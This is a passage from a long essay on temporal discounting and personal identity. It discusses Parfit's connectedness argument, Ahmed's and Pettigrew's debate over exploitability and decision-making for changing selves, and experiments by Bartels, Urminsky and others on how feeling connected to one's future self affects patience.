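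Most people don't know how fast their memories and traits fade. Some experiments suggest that people discount more when they feel less connected to a later self, but presumably they don't calculate rates of decay. Someone who guessed that her links as a whole disappear at a constant rate would discount exponentially and be safe. Ahmed answers that Parfit was describing what is reasonable, and a standard that works only for people who don't know their own psychology is a poor one. Alice also doesn't need exact rates. If she knows that traits generally outlast memories, she knows that her connectedness will fall more slowly later on.

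### Whether one day must be like another

Strotz's result applies only to someone who is stationary, and Ahmed describes how a person who isn't could avoid exploitation. Suppose Alice gives each calendar date a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of days since some starting date. On the starting date, waiting from day 1 to day 2 reduces a benefit's value to her by a third, but waiting from day 8 to day 9 reduces it by only a tenth. On day 7, the wait from day 8 to day 9 still reduces it by a tenth, because each weight is fixed to a date. She never changes her mind, so no trader can exploit her. The man who was always indifferent to Tuesdays was safe for the same reason.

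Alice becomes more patient the longer she lives, but Ahmed sees no reason why the length of her past should affect her concern for her future. Parfit's argument can't justify this pattern either, because connectedness doesn't appear in the formula.

Pettigrew replies that connectedness itself can make a person treat one day differently from another. Suppose nothing memorable happens to Alice on 1 March, and by the next day she has forgotten most of it. On 1 September her first child is born, or a law she has campaigned for all her life passes. She will remember that day, so on 1 September she is more closely connected to her next-day self than she was on 1 March. She can therefore discount differently on the two days without being superstitious about dates.

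This is a good answer to the claim that rationality requires stationarity, but it doesn't protect Alice from exploitation. A person who is not time-consistent is exploitable whether or not she is stationary. To be safe, Alice must on Tuesday value a wait from Wednesday to Thursday exactly as she did on Monday. After the birth of a child, the two values would match only by luck. If Alice valued that wait at 0.8 on Monday and became more patient overnight, so that on Tuesday she valued it at 0.5 instead of 0.2, a trader could still profit from the difference between her Monday and Tuesday values.

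Pettigrew acknowledges that some people's days are all much alike, and that if such a person discounts her future selves according to her connectedness to them, her discounting will be stationary and she will be exploitable. So he restates Ahmed's argument with the weaker conclusion that some people who discount as Parfit suggests are irrational. He rejects this version too, because he denies that being exploitable makes anyone irrational.

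### Two theatre tickets

In Pettigrew's example, a friend has two spare tickets for this evening, one for *Hamilton* and one for *In the Heights*, and offers you the second for free. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket instead. By the afternoon you have changed your mind, and you pay a little again to swap back. You have now paid twice and hold the ticket you could have had for free. The saver lost money in the same way when she traded a flat for a cabin and back.

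Pettigrew thinks you have merely changed your mind. You had no reason to expect these particular offers, and no other preferences would have served you better for every possible set of offers. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have avoided both payments. But if your friend had let you choose only once, in the morning, those preferences would have led you to pick the show you actually liked less at the time.

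Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. They will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and sell for £4 a bet that costs them £10 if Andi is under six feet. They lose £5 or £15, depending on Andi's height. Pettigrew doesn't think this possible loss is enough to make them irrational, since they may never meet anyone who offers both bets. The better reason to call them irrational, which builds on a result by the statistician Mark Schervish, is that some other set of beliefs would earn them more on average across all the bets they might face, however tall Andi is. That comparison needs a fixed measure of how good each payout is. Pettigrew argues that there is no fixed measure when someone's preferences change, because they value the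 payouts differently in the morning and the afternoon.

This seems right about the tickets, but Alice's two selves can agree on more than it suggests. Suppose that on Monday, and again on Tuesday, a trader picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and offers her that many units on Wednesday for one unit on Thursday. If she follows her own weights each day, she accepts anything above 0.8 on Monday and anything above 0.2 on Tuesday. Over the two days, she loses an average of 0.14 units by Monday's weights and gains an average of 0.46 by Tuesday's. If she accepted anything above 0.5 on both days, she would lose only 0.05 by Monday's weights and gain 0.55 by Tuesday's. This rule is better on average by both sets of weights, so she doesn't need a neutral measure to see that her present habit is wasteful. The result depends on her expecting similar offers on both days.

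Her case also differs from a single change of mind. In the morning you didn't know you would come to prefer the other show, and you might have thought that preference a mistake. Alice has the same attitude on Monday as on Tuesday, and it produces the reversal every time two dates come closer. Podgorski's point about the patient who cares less about past pain seems to apply to her too. She can hardly blame her Tuesday self for an attitude she already holds on Monday.

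Pettigrew has a further reason to defend such reversals. He thinks people should decide by combining the preferences of their past, present and future selves, with weights that may depend on how closely connected those selves are. The weights shift as a person ages. Suppose that at thirty the saver gives her present preferences full weight and those of her seventy-year-old self a third of that. At seventy she may do the opposite, and so want to reverse what she did at thirty. She could avoid this by giving every self the same weight throughout her life, but Pettigrew fears that she would then feel alienated from her decisions, because they would depend largely on selves she barely recognises as her own.

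### No self has made a mistake

Some philosophers would say that this person can't be accused of irrationality over time, because rationality applies to a person at a single moment. Podgorski (2016) quotes Brian Hedden's claim that "the locus of rationality, so to speak, is the time-slice". Hedden thinks that, for judging whether someone is rational, the relation between two of her selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Sarah Moss is sympathetic to this approach, and Pettigrew finds her defence of changing one's mind compelling.

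On this view, each of Alice's selves does what is best by its own weights, and the loss comes from how their choices combine. Similarly, if two parents each hire a tutor to help their own child win the same school place, their efforts may cancel out and leave both parents poorer. People don't conclude from this that it is irrational to care more about one's own child. Parfit can easily accept this comparison between one person's selves and separate people because of his view of personal identity.

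The time-slice view is harder to accept in other cases. Hedden discusses a physicist called Frank, who changes his mind constantly and frivolously about how to interpret quantum mechanics. At breakfast he is fairly sure there are many universes, and by mid-morning he has given up the idea. Frank seems irrational even if his opinions are coherent at every moment. A time-slice theorist can reply that Frank's evidence hasn't changed, so at one of those times he must believe something it doesn't support. But this assumes that the evidence supports only one opinion. The reply has no obvious equivalent for Alice unless there is also a correct amount of concern for Thursday, and under Parfit's argument she may choose how much to care.

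Podgorski rejects the time-slice view and holds that the norms of rationality govern processes that unfold over time. A critic who agreed could ask how Alice came to value Thursday less. She only applied the same function again on Tuesday, with Thursday a day closer, and hadn't learned or reconsidered anything since Monday. The saver's view of wild land, by contrast, might change because of decades of experience.

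Alice can also cooperate with herself more easily than the two parents can with each other. On Monday she can resolve to refuse the Tuesday trade, and on Tuesday she will remember the resolution and her reasons for it. If she never tries this, even though both her selves would gain, we can reasonably call her a poor planner. It is less clear that her attitude toward Thursday is irrational. Ahmed claims only that exploitability gives us a reason to call it irrational.

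### Athletes who risk a brain injury

*The Prudential Rationality of Risking Traumatic Brain Injury in Dangerous Sport* (2025) applies Parfit's argument to elite athletes in sports such as American football, mixed martial arts and motor racing, who can compete at that level only while they are young and may damage their brains in doing so. Since connectedness fades over time, an athlete may reasonably discount her distant well-being and take proportionately greater risks with it. The article claims that, for many athletes, the risk of brain injury is no greater than this discount justifies.

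Whether the risk is proportionate depends on the figures. Suppose, for illustration, that a career would give an athlete 3 extra units of well-being a year for ten years, but with a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 units a year for the last twenty years of her life. The gain is 30 units and the expected loss is 40, so if she were equally concerned about her whole life, she would not play. If she gives those last years half weight, the loss counts as only 20 and she would play. At a 40 per cent risk, the discounted loss is 40, so she should not play. The article doesn't specify what level of risk is proportionate, and on its account Parfit's argument supports only reduced concern for one's old age, not indifference to it.

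The last years of a life may also matter more than earlier ones to how well it goes overall, which would offset the discount. In reply, the article cites Lara Buchak's view that people can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to the best and worst outcomes of a gamble. But an athlete who likes risk enough could then justify playing without any discount for weakened links.

*The Prudential Rationality of Risking Traumatic Brain Injury in Dangerous Sport* argues that the same discount does not justify taking heroin for fun, because there must be some real good to weigh against the risk. Sport offers achievement, resilience and the chance to extend one's limits, but most people who take dangerous drugs do not, on reflection, value doing so. The article allows that there may be rare exceptions.

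The article also considers whether the athlete wrongs her later self. Paul Schofield holds that we owe our later selves whatever they could legitimately demand of us if they could speak to us now. The article answers that once the links have weakened enough, a distant self is more like a stranger, who can demand much less. But even strangers can usually demand that we not expose them to serious danger. The article replies that people who cause climate change foresee harm to others, while the athlete foresees only a risk to herself. This distinction seems too weak to excuse her. A drunk driver also foresees only a risk, and he wrongs the people he endangers even if he hits no one.

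Brain injury raises a special difficulty for discounting by connectedness, because it can destroy memory and character as well as well-being. Suppose the athlete would give her old age a weight of 0.5 if she stayed healthy, but only 0.1 if an injury had destroyed most of its links to her present self. She would still mind losing the healthy years. But if the injury also made her miserable, she would give that misery only a fifth of the weight she otherwise would, because the injury had made her a different sort of person. Parfit could say of her, as he did of the boy who starts to smoke, that she may not be irrational but does wrong.

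Finally, the article gives two replies to Ahmed. The first is that future bias also makes people exploitable, at least if they are averse to risk, and few of us regard that bias as a mistake. But Dougherty took the same result as evidence against the bias, so the comparison could count against both attitudes. The article also suggests that an athlete may, or even should, become more patient as her links to earlier selves decay, because the remaining links become more important to preserve. But greater patience protects her from exploitation only if it increases at exactly the rate that time consistency requires, and the value of old memories doesn't guarantee that it will.

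A simpler defence is to care about later selves more than connectedness warrants. On the article's reading, Parfit says that nobody has to do this, which leaves people free to do it. An athlete who loses half her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits every decade could ignore the memories and discount by traits alone, using 0.8^T with T in decades. Her concern would never fall below her connectedness, and because the function is exponential, no trader could exploit her. But the weight she gives to life forty years ahead would rise from about 0.24 to 0.41, which would make the risk of injury harder to justify.

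## Students told that graduation will change them

Parfit argued that someone may reasonably care less about a later self to whom she is less connected. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) tested whether people actually do so by studying 141 students at a large university in the American Midwest, one or two weeks before they graduated.

Each student read one of two passages that described graduation as a major change in daily life. According to the first, core identity changes more than anything else at this time, and the characteristics that make people who they are will probably change radically. According to the second, identity changes least, because those characteristics are fixed by the end of adolescence. The students summarised their passage in one sentence, and the researchers dropped seven whose summaries were blank or wrong.

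The students then made eight choices between receiving a $120 gift card in a week and receiving one worth between $120 and $240 in a year. One student would win a card, and a random draw would decide which of the winner's choices counted, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Students who had read that they would change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait a year, compared with $51 for those who had read that they would stay the same.

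If the passages made no difference, a gap in patience this large would turn up by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The effect was small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in patience that the type of gift card did not explain. Even the students who read that they would stay the same wanted over 40 per cent extra to wait a year, far more than a bank would pay them. Most of their impatience must have had other causes, unless they disbelieved the passage.

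### Fear of choosing the wrong shop

A student who expects to be richer next year has an ordinary reason to want the money now. Bartels and Urminsky checked for this and found that the passages did not significantly change how much money or free time students expected to have. But a student who expects to change may worry that she will no longer like what she has chosen. She could have this uncertainty about her future preferences while caring fully about her later self.

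To separate the two, the researchers recruited 118 people aged 18 to 29, who read similar passages about young adulthood. Each picked an online shop from a list of twenty, then chose between a gift card for $10 to $110 next week and one for $120 in a year. Half had to commit to the shop immediately, while the others could make their final choice when the card became usable, so they could switch shops if their tastes changed.

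The passages had much the same effect on people who could choose the shop later as on those who couldn't. If people were impatient only because they feared a change of taste, the passages should have mattered less to those who could choose later. People did value the flexibility, since they were more patient when they could delay the choice of shop.

The experiment had only about thirty people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. In a pretest with 73 people, those who read about instability also predicted somewhat more change in their own preferences, by about a third of a standard deviation. That difference is not statistically significant in so small a sample, but it is too large to dismiss.

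We also can't use gift cards to find out whether people care less about their later welfare or about their later wishes, because a card that someone can spend on whatever she then wants serves both. To study someone like the saver who keeps enough for a comfortable old age and gives the rest to a land trust, we would need an experiment in which she could provide for her later self without giving that self what it wants.

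### Two reasons or ten

In a third experiment, 97 students read that experts disagree about how stable identity is. Some then judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would stay the same over the next year, and the rest judged how easily they could think of ten. Ten reasons sound harder to find, and Bartels and Urminsky expected this to make people doubt that their identity was stable. The ten-reasons group did rate themselves as slightly less connected to the person they would be in a year (4.29 against 4.71).

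All the students imagined wanting a new laptop whose price would fall from $2,000 to $1,000 over twelve months. After the researchers adjusted for how much each student needed a computer, the two-reasons group was willing to wait an average of 1.8 months longer than the ten-reasons group. It also valued a dollar received in a year at 65 cents today, compared with 48 cents for the other group.

An online experiment with 71 adults gave similar figures for a year's delay, 66 cents and 54 cents. For a month's delay, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Both groups had much higher annualized discount rates over the month than over the year, and asking for ten reasons did not detectably widen this gap. Ahmed objected to Parfit that someone whose concern follows her connectedness will discount different delays at different rates. The participants did so, but the experiment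 provides no evidence that feeling less connected widened the gap between their rates.

### Frederick's missing correlation

Earlier, Shane Frederick (2003) had looked for a simpler sign that connectedness matters. He asked people how similar they would be to their present selves at various points in the future, and how much money at each point would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. People who expected to be very similar in twenty years were hardly more patient over that period than people who expected to be different.

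Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked 39 students similar questions. When they compared one student with another, they also found little correlation between expected change and patience. It was significant only for the five-year delay. They then compared each student's answers about different periods of her own future. Students were less patient over periods in which they expected to change more, with a median correlation of −0.65. Frederick's data show an even stronger pattern when analysed in a similar way. The more connectedness a person expected to lose over a delay, the smaller the share of a reward's value that remained after it, with a median correlation of −0.91.

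These correlations are weak evidence, though they look impressive. People expect to change fastest in the next few years, which is also the period they discount most steeply. Anything else that rises or falls quickly at first and then levels off would correlate with discounting in the same way. Bartels and Rips acknowledge this and give the perception of time as an example. Frederick had asked whether people who expect more change are more impatient than people who expect less, and his answer still holds for his data.

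A year after he and Rips published those doubts, Bartels had better evidence that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient. He and Urminsky asked 94 undergraduates how connected they felt, and three weeks later 57 of them chose between a $50 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year. The gap made the students less likely to guess that the researchers were interested in a link. The correlation between connectedness and patience was 0.29, and connectedness still predicted patience after the researchers controlled for impulsiveness, expected changes in taste and three other traits. Those five measures explained 12 per cent of the variation in patience, and adding connectedness raised this to 20 per cent.

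Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues, whose work Bartels and Urminsky describe, had reported in 2009 that people whose brain activity was most alike when they thought about their present and future selves tended to discount money less. They had also found that people with more money in property, investments and the bank tended to rate themselves as more similar to the person they would be in ten years. The second finding has the advantage of being about real wealth rather than hypothetical choices, but the influence could run either way, because someone who has bought a house and built up savings has reason to expect a settled life.

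Emily Pronin and colleagues tested more directly whether people treat a later self like someone else. They asked students how much of an unpleasant liquid they would drink for science. Students chose similar amounts for themselves next semester and for another participant now, but less for themselves if they had to drink it immediately. This fits Parfit's comparison between later selves and other people, but a semester presumably leaves most of a student's character intact, so lost connectedness can hardly be the whole explanation.

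### Conversions, kidnappings and rice

Bartels and Rips wanted to separate personal change from the passing of time, so they wrote life stories for six imaginary twenty-year-olds. Each character goes through one upheaval in ten, twenty or thirty years, such as a religious conversion, a year working in a war zone or six months held hostage. At the other two dates something minor happens, such as moving to Arizona to escape pollen or starting to like rice dishes.

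Students made choices as if they were each character, for example between $1,650 in five years and $4,740 in fifteen. They judged that an upheaval reduced connectedness by an average of 35 points out of 100, compared with 8 over a period without one. Their patience averaged 2.86 on a four-point scale when the wait included an upheaval, and 3.18 when it did not. The dates of the upheavals varied between characters, so distance in time cannot explain the difference.

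A convert or a former hostage might still have less use for money. Bartels and Rips therefore ran another version in which, according to separate raters, the large changes would reduce the desire for money and the chance of being paid no more than the small ones would. Students were again less patient across the large changes.

People who favour an earlier self over a later one should also want the later one to bear the burdens, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students preferred characters to have extra holidays before an upheaval. They were also slightly more willing to leave extra workdays until after it, but this difference was not significant. Most people like to get unpleasant things over with, which may have hidden part of the effect.

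Perhaps students were rewarding characters for being good and punishing them for becoming worse. The nobleman reasons somewhat like this when he calls his older self corrupted. Bartels and Rips think this explanation is unlikely here, since a character who has survived a kidnapping deserves sympathy rather than blame. They add that most people expect to become better with age. If people gave the most to their best selves, they would save their rewards for later, but they usually do the opposite.

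### Later tests

The experiments by Bartels and Urminsky were small, and most of their main results had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Results like these often shrink or disappear in larger samples. The contrast between two reasons and ten is also a very slight cue. When other researchers repeated two experiments that had used pictures of poverty and thoughts of death to alter people's patience, neither cue had an effect.

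A related claim has failed a retest. In *To Know and to Care* (2015), Bartels and Urminsky argued that people spend less when they both think about the future and care about it. Chandler and Kline Struhl tested this with new data in 2026, as part of SCORE, a project that checks published claims in the social sciences. People were less willing to buy something when reminded of what else they could do with the money, but the reminder had the same effect however connected they felt to their future selves. The graduation experiment tested a different claim, so this result doesn't refute that experiment's finding, but it lowers confidence in the wider theory.

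In *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity*, Hershfield (2024) observes that most research on the subject has used small or medium-sized convenience samples, so little is known about the general population. The article therefore uses a large, nationally representative sample. Such surveys can show how common it is to feel connected to one's future self, but not whether that feeling makes people patient.

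Attempts to strengthen the feeling have had encouraging but uncertain results. *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* reports a pilot study of about twenty people recovering from addiction. After a virtual-reality session, they felt more similar to their future selves, and their score for preferring delayed rewards rose from 0.26 to 0.36. But these are before-and-after figures for the same people, who might have answered differently the second time because they knew what the session was for.

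Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit (2022), in *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles and found that simply imagining future events had a medium-sized effect on choices about money and health. But someone can picture next summer's holiday in detail without feeling any closer to their future self. Connectedness itself plausibly has an effect, probably a modest one, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effect of imagination.

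### Monks who deny the self

A person who cares less about her later self gives up less, as she sees it, when she gives her money away. This might make it easier for the saver to endow her land trust. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) tested whether people who feel less connected to their future selves are more generous, and Scientific American's *When Neglecting One's Future Benefits Others* reports that they are.

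In a 2018 study, Shaun Nichols and colleagues looked for the same effect in Tibetan Buddhist monastics, comparing them with lay Tibetans, lay Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners. Buddhist doctrine denies that there is a lasting self, and the monastics rejected the idea of such a self more firmly than any other group. The researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous, but the monastics feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up some of their own life so that another person could live longer.

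One explanation is that people can sincerely hold a doctrine about the self without it changing what they fear or want. But the groups differed in many ways besides doctrine. Monastics spend a lot of time contemplating death, and they may value extra life because it would allow them more religious practice.

The result is also less damaging to Parfit than it may seem, because his discount depends on how many links to a later self survive. A monk can deny that he has a lasting self and still expect his memories, habits and vows to be much the same next year. The result does count against the hope that giving up belief in a lasting self is enough to make people calmer about death and kinder to others.

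### Expecting to stay the same

The graduating students had to read a passage before they considered how much they might change. Without such a prompt, people seem to expect too little change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked adults either how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all reported substantial past change and predicted much less for the future. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

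They also found that people would pay more to see their current favourite band in ten years than to see the band they had loved ten years ago perform today. A person who foresaw how her tastes would change would have less reason to pay extra. For values, the comparison depends on people's memories of what they used to care about, and they may exaggerate how different they were. But if the illusion is real, many people who seem to ignore their later preferences have failed to predict them, like the saver who buys a cabin because she assumes she will always love the mountains.

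The illusion should affect saving, because someone who underestimates how much she will change will feel closer to her later self than she would with an accurate forecast. If Bartels and Urminsky are right, this closeness will lead her to save more, but she will spend the money on things she won't want. Telling her the truth could improve her choices and reduce her savings. She might put less money aside and keep it in a form she can use for anything.

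### Whether they are right to care less

Bartels and Urminsky say their claims are only about how people behave. They add that impatience due to weak connectedness could be reasonable, depending on whether the person's beliefs about her later self are accurate. By that standard, some of the graduating students chose badly, because different students had read contradictory accounts of how much graduation would change them. But if a student took the early gift card because she wrongly believed she would change radically, her degree of concern for her future self may still have been reasonable given that belief.

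The students who thought about two reasons or ten are harder to defend. They had all read the same evidence, and being asked for ten reasons instead of two does not change how closely a student is connected to her future self. At most, a student who doubts that she could find ten has learned a little about herself. If this was enough to cut the value of next year's dollar from 65 cents to 48, her concern for her future self depended on a passing feeling. Parfit's argument does not justify that, because it permits people to care less only when the connections really are weaker.

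An experiment also can't establish how much discounting is justified. Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, presents a study intended to help quantify this. But suppose a student rates her similarity to her future self at 70 out of 100. To conclude that she may give that self 70 per cent of her full concern, we would have to assume that her concern should be proportional to her rating, which a survey can't establish.

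The rating may not measure the right thing either. Urminsky and Bartels note that the number of features two selves share is not always the best predictor of whether people judge them to be the same person. For instance, Brink's career-changer may have less in common with her younger self than a colleague who never rethought anything does, yet still be closely connected to that younger self.

A believer in temporal neutrality can accept all these findings and say that people are often unfair to their later selves. Parfit's argument would be unaffected even if every experiment failed to replicate, because it is about what a person may do, whether or not anyone does it. The findings bear more on Sidgwick's claim that neutrality is common sense. Students who choose to give an imaginary woman her money before a religious conversion do not seem to think that equal concern for all her years is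 obviously required.

Still, a choice made in a few minutes is weak evidence of what someone would accept on reflection. It would help to show the graduating students both passages, explain how each had affected people's choices, and let them choose again. Those who still preferred the smaller card because they expected to become different people would at least be endorsing the discount. A critic could no longer attribute their preference to the passage.

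## A career that will change what one values

Unlike the graduating students, Aneri, an invented character in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, has a say in whether she will change. She can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values independence, which the conservation job offers to some extent and police work hardly at all, so by her present values she should choose conservation. But she knows that recruits tend to take on the values of the people they work with. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity and would probably like her work slightly more than she would ever like conservation.

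Pettigrew cites research by Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014), which he takes to show that police training itself changes recruits' values, rather than that recruits join because their values were already changing.

The saver will want a flat at seventy whatever she does now, but Aneri will approve of police work only if she joins the police. Joining would therefore create the preference she might use to judge that choice.

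### Looking for values that stay the same

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, Aneri should give each possible result a utility, a number for how much she values it. She should then multiply each utility by the result's probability, add up the products for each job, and take the job with the higher total. But the theory doesn't specify which utilities to use if her values will change.

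Perhaps Aneri's deepest values will not change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. This person may have wanted physical pleasure all along and found it in different things. Aneri could likewise say that she has always wanted work that suits her. But if that were all she wanted, she should take whichever job would best suit the person it turned her into, and her love of independence would have no bearing on her choice.

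Aneri could also ask which values she would prefer to have. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but he wishes he cared a little more about frivolity. This gives him a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, because he would pick up some of her attitudes. Aneri has no wish to become a conformist, but if she joined the police, she might be glad to have become one. Her preferences about her own values may therefore change along with those values. Pettigrew rejects the approach partly for this reason. Strohmaier (2021), reviewing *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the idea deserves more than the three pages it gets.

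### A weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves, one of whom has to decide for all of them. Aneri proceeds as follows:

1. She lists the lives that each job might lead to, including the values she would have at each stage.
2. For each life, she works out how highly each self in it would rate that life, with all the ratings on one scale.
3. She takes a weighted average of those ratings, using weights that add up to 1.
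4. She multiplies each average by how likely she thinks that life is if she takes the job, adds up the results for each job, and chooses the job with the higher total.

In symbols, the value of a job a is

V(a) = Σ P(s given a) · [Σ α(s, i) · U(s, i)]

The first sum runs over the possible lives s and the second over the selves i in each life. P is the probability Aneri now assigns to each life, given that she takes the job, U(s, i) is self i's rating of life s, and α(s, i) is that self's weight.

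The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that all the agent's selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she uses the best evidence she has now. They could complain if she used only her present values, because values have no shared aim like truth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aneri now rates a life in the police at 6 and a life in conservation at 10. If she became an officer, she would come to rate it at 11. If she chose conservation, her values would not change and she would still rate it at 10. Let w be the weight given to her later self's ratings and 1 − w the weight given to her present self's.

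| Job | Present Aneri's rating | Later Aneri's rating, in that job | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 6 | 11 | 6 + 5w |
| Conservation | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Police work scores 6 against the alternative's 10 if she ignores her future preferences (w = 0), and 11 against 10 if she considers only those preferences (w = 1). It scores higher only if w is above 0.8, which means giving her later self more than four times as much weight as her present one.

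She may also be unsure whether she will change. If she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that police work will change her values, and that otherwise she will keep rating it at 6, then police work scores 6 + 3.75w, which is below 10 whatever weight she uses.

Most people choose a career when they are young, as Pettigrew notes, so Aneri may have many more future selves than present or past ones. If we count one self for each of forty years in the police, and none for her past, each future self needs only a little more than a tenth of her present self's weight for police work to be the better choice. If we counted one for each month, each would need even less. Dividing her life differently changes nothing about Aneri, so she should first decide how much her years as an officer matter in total.

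Bricker avoids this problem by giving every year of a life equal weight. Under his averaging rule, Aneri should join the police if she would spend forty contented years as an officer and has held her present values for less than ten. Pettigrew's formula allows equal weights but doesn't require them.

### The life she does not lead

The table leaves out what Aneri the officer would think of conservation work. She might rate it at 1 and be very glad she had turned it down. But she would exist only if Aneri joined the police, so the calculation doesn't use her opinion of conservation work.

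Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, had already argued that when we judge whether a life is the prudent choice, we should ignore what the person would have thought of it if she had lived differently. His example is someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Suppose she would rate marriage at 7 and single life at 8 if she married, but single life at 3 and marriage at 4 if she stayed single. If we ignore her ratings of the life she doesn't lead, we compare 7 with 3, and marriage is better as far as her later preferences are concerned.

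Pettigrew says Bykvist's article comes closest to what he is trying to do. But Bykvist asks what is prudent, whereas Pettigrew asks what it is rational to choose and allows the chooser to give her present values extra weight.

This helps explain why "I'll be glad I did it" is often a bad argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has discussed such reasoning, and Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceived now would be very likely to develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but the risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would love a later child just as much. Pettigrew concludes that her later ratings cancel out, so she should act on her present preference for a child without the risk.

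His verdict seems right, but it depends on what Deborah wants now. If she were indifferent between the two pregnancies, the same calculation would permit either. Most people would still tell her to wait, for the child's sake, just as Parfit criticises the young smoker for what he does to the old man he will become.

### Fernando's pension

Fernando's choice will not affect his values. His pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities after he retires. He would like to accept, and he can't reverse the decision later. But he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

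Suppose he rates joining the scheme at 10 today and staying out at 6, but on retirement would rate joining at 4 and staying out at 12. If his later ratings get weight w and his present ones get 1 − w, joining scores 10 − 6w and staying out scores 6 + 6w, so he should join if w is less than a third. When w is 0.2, for example, joining scores 8.8 and staying out scores 7.2.

Now suppose the retired Fernando wants his portraits so passionately that he rates staying out at 60. With the same weight, staying out wins by 16.8 to 8.8. Pettigrew thinks Fernando shouldn't stay out just because his later self will have more extreme wishes. So Pettigrew proposes that, other things being equal, a self should get less weight the further its values are from the present self's, at least about the possible outcomes of the present choice. The later Fernando would then get less weight as his passion grows.

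Joining would become the better choice again only if the weight fell below one fifteenth. Pettigrew expects the passion and the falling weight to balance out, but whether they do depends on how quickly the weight falls, and he gives no rate. The proposal would also count against a retired Fernando who desperately wanted the money for medical treatment that his younger self considered unnecessary, because it gives a wish less weight the stronger it is.

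The scheme also takes away an option that the older Fernando would have used. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* notes that binding a later self seems to reduce that self's autonomy. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person rather than to each self, Fernando may be directing his own life. Pettigrew leaves open which view is correct. The nobleman's wife has to settle a similar question when her husband asks her to revoke the document.

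### What fixes the weights

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives Fernando little guidance. Rationality requires only that his weights add up to 1, so he can justify either decision by choosing suitable weights. Pettigrew adds that some weights are more reasonable than others, and that closeness in memories and values favours the charity.

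Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants the portraits but knows that she will want to give to charity when she retires. If closeness to her present values decides the matter, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for her to give her later self more weight because that self has better values. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but then the result depends mostly on a judgement about which values are better. Burri still recommends the book to people looking for practical guidance, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better.

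Fernanda's case also suggests why Fernando's seems so easy. In a 2018 draft of the book, Fernando expects to want the money for his children instead of for portraits. Closeness of values gives him the same reason to choose the charity in both versions, but many people will hesitate more over that choice when he expects to want the money for his children.

Writing for a general audience in 2021, Pettigrew compared what we owe our future selves to a moral duty and admitted that this duty leaves us a lot of freedom in setting the weights. The duty still seems to rule out ignoring future preferences altogether, at least for Fernando, who will one day retire, whether or not he has the money for his portraits.

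It is less clear that Aneri owes anything to a police officer who will never exist if she chooses conservation. If she turns the police down, none of her later selves will be sorry. She can therefore ignore the officer's preferences without wronging anyone, much as people don't wrong the children they decide not to have. The duty begins to matter if she joins, because her decisions will then affect an officer who will exist.

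Donald Bruckner's *Prudence and Justice* (2004) bases prudence on a contract between a person's selves. A contract could give a different result from a weighted average of their ratings. Suppose Fernando could give any share of his pension from nothing to 10 per cent, and each self's rating rose or fell at a constant rate with the share. The average would be highest at nothing or at 10 per cent, unless all the shares tied, but selves who had to agree might settle on 5 per cent.

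The contract fits Fernando's case better than Aneri's. His younger and older selves will both exist, so each has something to bargain over. Aneri's future self as a police officer would exist only if the contract favoured police work, and it is unclear whether she should help make it.

Pettigrew objects to giving all selves equal weight, both because of the fear of alienation and because it would reward people for becoming easy to please. Equal weights might still look like a neutral starting point. They would also keep a person's weights from shifting as she ages, so she could not be exploited through such shifts.

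### Two selves on one scale

The threshold of 0.8 depends on the officer's rating of 11 being on the same scale as the present Aneri's 6 and 10. Economists usually measure utility by a person's preferences over gambles. We could set Aneri's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100. If she is indifferent between the conservation job and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 70.

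But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary. If we add 3 to every rating the officer gives, she will make the same choices as before, but police work will now score 6 + 8w and win at any weight above 0.5. Pettigrew compares averaging such ratings to calculating the Earth's mean temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other.

Economists and philosophers face the same difficulty when they compare different people. John Harsanyi suggested that someone could imagine being each person in each situation and rank the results. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for selves whose values are very different from their own. Another suggestion is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But then a man could raise the value of a lemon ice cream by imagining worse tortures, because the ice cream would be further from the worst outcome he could imagine.

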